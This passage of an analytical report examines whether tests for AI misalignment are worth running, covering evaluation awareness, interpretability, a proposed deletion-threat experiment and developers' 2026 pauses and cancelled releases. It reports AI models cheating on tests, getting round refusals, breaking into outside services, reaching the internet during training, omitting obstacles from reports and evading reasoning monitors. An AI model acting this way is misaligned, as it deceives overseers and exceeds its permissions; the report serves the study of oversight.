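The direction of the effect matters because recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would be enough to make a test of that model misleading.

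OpenAI found the opposite in a test of whether models respect warnings. In a study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' test results with similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being evaluated far more often there. They may have done worse because they misjudged the test's purpose. Models respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought they were being tested on resisting malicious instructions. The tests only approximately matched the real cases.

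Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In the Astra system card, UK AISI notes earlier incidents in which other developers' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated, then acted outside their permitted scope. So a model that misbehaves only when it believes its surroundings are simulated can still do real damage.

Evaluation awareness can therefore raise a test's false-positive rate as well as lower its sensitivity. If honest agents behaved carelessly in tests that looked artificial, raising the false-positive rate from 10% to 40%, the test's value to the firm would fall from 12.4 to 3.7 even if it still caught 80% of evaders.

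A distorted test may still rank models correctly. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A firm could use such a ranking to choose between two agents. But to divide its safeguard budget, the firm needs to know how likely its agent is to be an evader, and a ranking doesn't provide that.

### Making tests more realistic

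One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its employees and had Astra carry out the last step of each, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real version from a pair of real and simulated versions, it was wrong 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests but more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%.

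Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's advantage was slightly larger in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, which suggests that evaluation awareness did not cause the difference. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, which had become less informative in Astra, so some of the lower flag count could be due to misbehaviour being harder to see.

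Replaying ordinary work also reveals little about rare events. The monitor flagged neither model in OpenAI's most severe category, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were representative and the monitor missed nothing, zero cases in 54,218 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000. At that rate, an agent would take such actions in about 55 of every million tasks. A model trying to evade detection might also be waiting for a situation that the sample didn't contain.

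Realism also takes continuing work to maintain. OpenAI warns that a newer model may easily recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to an older one, so the firm would have to remeasure its test's sensitivity whenever it changed models.

### Looking inside the model

If a model recognises a test without saying so, researchers may still find signs of that recognition in the model's internal computations. They can then suppress these signs and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such experiments. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, suppressing these signs made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more in some cases, but it remained at least as well aligned as earlier models.

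Suppressing test awareness is more useful than counting how often a model mentions tests, because it gives an estimate of how much awareness changes the result. It also suggests that Sonnet 4.5's good scores were partly real. But the method depends on having found the right patterns, and if some awareness remains after the suppression, it will underestimate the effect of awareness.

Evidence from a model's internals may also fail when the firm most needs it. Kovařík and colleagues think a model may find it harder to evade interpretability methods than ordinary tests, but see no reason to assume it couldn't. Redwood Research, in a critique of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, argues that if the model had been misaligned, the assessment would probably have been less reliable than other evidence suggested. A method that works very well on ordinary models may therefore miss many models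 that try to evade detection.

### Keeping tests out of training

Amodei's advice not to train on the results of interpretability applies to other diagnostics too. OpenAI built several of its tests after it finished training Astra. One of them measures whether the model tries to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal of a request. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of attempts and Astra in none. In the test of whether models respect warnings, Sol got round the obstacle in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%.

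Astra can't have learned to pass these particular tests, so the improvement is better evidence than a gain on a test used in training. But a model can recognise that it's being tested even if it hasn't seen the test before. When a model reasons about how it will be graded, OpenAI suggests treating the results much like those from a test it saw in training.

Keeping a diagnostic out of training may not preserve it either. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra became better at controlling its chain of thought during training, and OpenAI doesn't know why. Training against evaluation awareness could make matters worse. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, another talk published by FAR.AI, warns that models could still recognise tests but show it less.

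### Making it costly to hide

Even a model that recognises a test will sometimes reveal that it is misaligned if it has enough to lose by hiding it. Guive proposes truthfully telling a newly trained model that its developers will soon delete it. The model can accept deletion, try to escape from a secure data centre, or admit to scheming in return for a later reward. A schemer would normally do best to behave well and wait for a better opportunity, but here it would be deleted before one came.

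Guive estimates that 55% of schemers and 5% of other models would try to escape, while 30% of schemers and 90% of other models would accept deletion. An escape attempt would therefore raise the probability of scheming from 10% to about 55%, and acceptance would lower it to about 4%. If these guesses were right and the finding applied to the firm's agent, the experiment would be worth about 9.7 in the illustration. That figure counts any other outcome as a third, ambiguous result. It is lower than the 12.4 from the original test, but the experiment is meant to work on a model that knows what is happening.

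Guive considers the objection that the model might not believe the threat, and suggests that the developers sign a contract to pay a ruinous sum if they fail to carry it out. Guive also considers that the model might accept deletion to make people trust future models. This is plausible if it expects those models to share its goals, and cares about whether the goals are achieved rather than about its own part in achieving them. It might also hope that future AIs would reward its sacrifice, although future humans might equally reward a model that confessed.

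The fourth and most damaging objection is that a harmless model might try to escape because it is imitating the rebellious computers of science fiction. If this raised a harmless model's chance of trying from 5% to 25%, an attempt would raise the probability that the model is scheming to only about 20%. Guive proposes tracing which training documents most influenced the attempt and discounting the attempt if they were stories about evil AIs, but this would work only if the tracing were reliable.

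One commenter argues that most of the effect comes from the reward, which developers could offer without a threat. The reply is that a schemer can turn down an ordinary offer and wait, so a refusal is stronger evidence that the model isn't scheming when it faces deletion. The experiment could almost double the cost of training if a developer ran it alone, and Guive accepts that it might wrong a model that deserves moral consideration. Companies could share the cost, or reduce it by deleting a variant that split from the main model partway through training. But the variant might have different goals from the model the firm uses, and if the goals were the same, it would have more reason to sacrifice itself.

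### Reacting to flags and clean results

None of these remedies gives the firm a sensitivity it can rely on. But most of the harm from a gamed test comes from clean results, so the firm can limit that harm by strengthening its evasion-resistant safeguards after a flag and keeping its original split after a clean result. The table shows how much each way of using the test changes value compared with not testing, in loss units.

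| | Test catches 80% of evaders | Evaders look like other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Act on flags and clean results | +12.4 | −13.8 |
| Act on flags only | +7.1 | −2.5 |

If the firm thinks the two cases equally likely, acting on both results is worth −0.7 on average, acting on flags alone is worth +2.3, and planning on the average of the two sensitivities, as before, is worth about +3.6. Acting on both results beats acting on flags alone only when the firm is at least 68% confident that evaders aren't gaming the test.

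A firm that acts only when a test flags a problem has no way to relax its safeguards, which is a serious drawback if they slow its agent down. Such a firm would gain more from spending on realistic tests or internal evidence until it trusted a clean result enough to act on it.

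## Whether findings of misalignment change what developers do

Even a test that reliably catches evaders is worth nothing if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. In the illustration, which uses invented numbers, suppose the firm has only a 30% chance of acting on the result and otherwise keeps its original split. The test is then worth 30% of 12.4, or about 3.7.

The test's value falls further if the firm pays for it out of its safeguard budget, because that money is gone whether or not the firm acts on the result. A test costing one of the ten units was worth buying for a firm certain to use the result. For a firm with a 30% chance of using it, the expected loss is 44.9 with the test and 42.3 without it. The test is worth buying only if the chance of acting is at least about 48%.

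Developers may also act more readily on clean results than on flags, because a clean result lets them relax safeguards that slow their agents down, while acting on a flag means delay and expense. A firm that acted on every clean result and ignored every flag would still gain 5.3 from a test that caught 80% of evaders. But if evaders looked just like other agents, the same firm would be 11.3 worse off than if it had not tested.

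### Deploying a model known to scheme

Shlegeris thinks people who work on AI safety underrate the possibility that the first models powerful enough to transform the economy will scheme fairly obviously and not very well, and that their developers will deploy them anyway, out of recklessness or because of competition. The developer would then already know that the model schemes, so better ways of detecting scheming would add little, and it would be more useful to have better ways of reducing the harm the model could do.

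His argument assumes that an early scheming model would find it hard to escape. He would not be shocked if it had only a 1% chance of escaping each time it tried, even from a fairly irresponsible developer. At that rate it would need 69 attempts to have an even chance of escaping, and staff would probably have caught it many times by then. They might still be unable to train the scheming away, because that may take far more examples than they have collected.

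The illustration supports Shlegeris's ranking when the firm is nearly sure that it has an evader. At a probability of 95%, learning the type for certain is worth only 4.8, whereas better designs that raised from 0.3 to 0.5 the rate at which evasion-resistant spending reduces losses would cut the expected loss by about 41. At a probability of 10%, the same improvement is worth 14.5 and certainty is worth 32.9, so the ranking reverses. His conclusion therefore holds only if the scheming is obvious and the developer is undeterred.

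Critics reply that clear proof of scheming would provoke a strong response from governments, so a developer couldn't carry on as before. But the proof might be clear only to some people. Staff who read a model's logs every day might be sure it was scheming, while a minister who had heard about one ambiguous incident could reasonably doubt it. A company under pressure might also convince itself that the model wasn't scheming, or train away each example it caught until the scheming was no longer obvious.

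A finding can still help a developer that deploys the model anyway. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* notes that staff who believe the evidence can supervise the model differently, even if they aren't allowed to make it much less useful, and that researchers can use the detector to try out fixes. It adds that a finding might slightly increase support for safety work or trigger an earlier company commitment. In the illustration, a firm that had already committed eight of its ten units still gained 7.0 from the test, so a developer with limited freedom to respond can have good reason to test its model.

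### Evidence that persuades people

Stronger responses, such as withdrawing a model, depend on convincing people who did not run the tests. Redwood Research argues that the evidence for these will have to rest largely on behaviour that many people can understand. Suppose researchers train a detector to read a model's internal state, and it indicates that a change proposed for the firm's software would have terrible consequences, probably not by accident, but no engineer can see how, even after an explanation. Redwood doubts that this would persuade a company to take drastic action, even if theory and experiment supported the detector very well.

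If Redwood is right, catching models misbehaving can only help developers so much. Once a model's sabotage is too subtle for people to understand, even when other AI systems help explain it, the model could do harm without leaving evidence that would persuade developers to act.

An objection is that a good internal probe doesn't have to convince anyone by itself. When it fires, researchers can look for a situation where the model does something plainly bad, or discover that the probe raised a false alarm. Redwood accepts this use of probes but warns that researchers who search too hard might be able to make any model look misaligned. The remaining dispute is over how often researchers will be able to find plainly bad behaviour after a probe fires.

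In his 2025 essay, Amodei says the debate about deceptive AI is polarised partly because nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. People are left with theoretical arguments, which some find compelling and others laughable. He hopes interpretability might settle the matter by showing what happens inside the model, as a medical scan can for a patient. But doctors trust scans because long experience has connected them with what surgeons later find, and researchers have no comparable record for detecting scheming in a model's thoughts.

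So far, the company decisions of 2026 fit Redwood's view better than Amodei's, because the main ones followed something a model had done, in a test or outside one. They are weak evidence against Amodei's view, since it isn't clear that anyone had strong internal evidence to present.

### What developers changed in 2026

| Decision | What prompted it | What changed | Disclosed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
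| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Two weeks of some training, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model that reached the internet during training | Training without internet access | 11 days and a large amount of computing power |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of the model's behaviour | No October release | A wait until 17 November for the next version |

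The clearest case of a test changing a decision is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose October release OpenAI cancelled after testing. OpenAI said in late September that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Saachi Jain, who is responsible for safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had regressed in two respects, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026). OpenAI also began reviewing how it defines high-risk tests, isolates its systems and handles passwords, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*.

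OpenAI could decide that GPT-6.1 Astra was unfit for customers and stop the release even if the tests did not establish the model's type. Moon's (2026) headline, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, suggests an evader, while OpenAI's own description would fit a model that is merely careless about its instructions and its reports. OpenAI would have needed to know the type to choose between more review and more isolation.

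It is harder to tell how much the finding changed the model that customers eventually got. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out two and a half to seven weeks after the cancelled release would have, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better in some tests at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning.

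Leaving out obstacles is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1. The comparison is with the earlier GPT-6, so the new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1. Outsiders can't tell from this comparison whether OpenAI repaired the fault or accepted a milder form of it. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

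Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August after its models had broken into Hugging Face and four other services. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs helped to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (quoted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The theory recommends waiting for evidence before a costly step when the decision can wait. But OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

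In September OpenAI paused again, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. METR and Redwood Research found several more, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

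This search tested the safeguards rather than the model, and its results led directly to repairs. OpenAI then went further and cut its most advanced models off from the internet during training, citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. In other words, it adopted a safeguard that is hard to evade because it couldn't yet rely on knowing how its models would behave.

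Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and reassigned about 150 engineers. It disclosed in its October IPO filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

These steps look surprising given that Anthropic revised its main safety policy in February. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A finding that would once have obliged Anthropic to stop might now change nothing if a rival were close behind. This weakens one of the routes on Redwood's list, the commitment a company makes before it knows what it will find.

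Anthropic nonetheless paused some work six months later, so the policy is an imperfect guide to its conduct. But stopping particular training environments for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

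These cases are not enough to estimate how likely a developer is to act on a finding of misalignment. Companies announce pauses and cancelled releases but have little reason to announce worrying results that they set aside, so an estimate based on public decisions would be too high. The decisions do weaken the idea that competition leaves developers no room to act. OpenAI withheld a model for faults much milder than obvious scheming while it was racing Anthropic. But Shlegeris has more powerful models in mind, and their developers would give up more by waiting.

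### Findings that arrive after the loss

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. The August pause also followed early evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest level of hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. An incident is hard to ignore and shows how a model behaves in a real situation, but by then somebody has already been harmed.

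Suppose that an evader's harm builds up steadily and an incident reveals it halfway through. The firm in the illustration then moves its whole budget to evasion-resistant safeguards and saves half of the 162 units it could have saved by knowing from the start. With a 10% chance of an evader, the expected saving is 8.1 units, more than twice the 3.7 from an early test that the firm acts on only 30% of the time. If the evader instead leaks every customer's records at once, the incident reveals it too late for the firm to save anything.

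OpenAI had a warning in July, before the attack on Hugging Face later that month. Agents it was testing caused an outage, and the company opened a security incident on 5 July. According to OpenAI, its security team closed off the weaknesses it knew about, rebuilt the affected system and let the hacking tests resume. The finding could have informed both how to repair the system and whether to keep running those agents in it, but the repairs dealt only with the first decision.

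Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the protections already on its public products would have prevented the attack. It ran the agents without those protections because it expected the isolated test environment to contain the agents. More information about whether the agents were misaligned would have helped less than examining the isolation more closely.

Findings made after release are expensive for the developer too. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it may discover a model's abilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify it "at significant expense". Testing before release gives the company a chance to avoid that expense, and therefore a commercial reason to act on the results.

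### What developers spend on safeguards

No developer seems to have published figures for how it divides its spending between safeguards and diagnostics, or, within safeguards, between catching errors and resisting evasion. OpenAI describes its spending but gives no numbers. It says that when outside customers use Astra, it monitors all of the model's tool use for signs of misalignment, at "significant compute cost", and that it gives "considerable compute" to AI agents that look for ways to make its models misbehave.

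Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express. That total includes developing its models and running them for customers, so it doesn't show how much the company spends on safeguards. The number of engineers reassigned, 150, is closer to a measure of effort, but it is hard to interpret unless we know how long they stayed on the new work and what they would otherwise have done.

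Skilled staff may be harder to reassign than money. etnet reports that an OpenAI employee who works on agent safety called the previous few months "hell" for the company's safety teams and said he had missed his sister's wedding. If a few experienced people have to carry out every response, each finding is worth less, as it is when most of the budget is already committed.

Spending figures would show how likely a developer thinks an evader is. If a company faced the same losses as in the illustration and spent two of its ten units on evasion-resistant safeguards, it would be acting as though the chance of an evader were about 1.6%. If it spent five units after a worrying test, the implied chance would be about 9%. Outsiders could compare the two to see how much the finding had changed the company's estimate, whatever it said in public. They would also need to know its loss estimates, since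 it might spend more because it feared greater damage than before.

### Whose losses count

A developer deciding whether to pay for a test will usually consider its own losses first. Suppose an evader would cause 1,000 units of loss, with only 300 falling on the developer and the rest on its customers and other people. The developer would then put 3.2 units into evasion-resistant safeguards instead of 5.2, and the test would be worth 6.8 units to it. But if it ran the test and acted on the result in its own interest, total losses, including other people's, would fall by 14.7 units. If the test cost 10 units, the developer would refuse to buy it, even though the test would reduce total losses by more than its price.

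The larger a disaster, the more its total harm exceeds the developer's own loss, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks and that it can't assure them its efforts to reduce those risks will succeed, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Its shareholders would bear only a small part of the loss from such a catastrophe.

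Anthropic's legal form might narrow the gap. The company is a public benefit corporation, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. A trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors. But the duty to balance these interests doesn't fix how much weight each one gets, so an outsider can't infer from it how much Anthropic would pay for a test.

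Other people can also use a finding if the developer shares it. ANI reports that OpenAI told the maintainers of outside software about weaknesses it had found, and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Those organisations could then check their own systems. But Australian authorities complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell them that one of its agents had got into a government website in June, according to UA.News.

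A developer may prefer not to find out whether its model is misaligned. A serious finding could delay a profitable release, bring lawsuits or strengthen the case for regulation, and a company that never runs the test avoids all of these for a while. Redwood Research suggests a legally binding contract that would take effect if somebody detected misalignment, in effect a bet between people who worry about it more and people who worry less. Such a contract would penalize a developer for ignoring a finding, but it would also give the developer another reason not to look. It would work better if somebody else chose and ran the tests. Anthropic has agreed to admit outside evaluators, who might do this.
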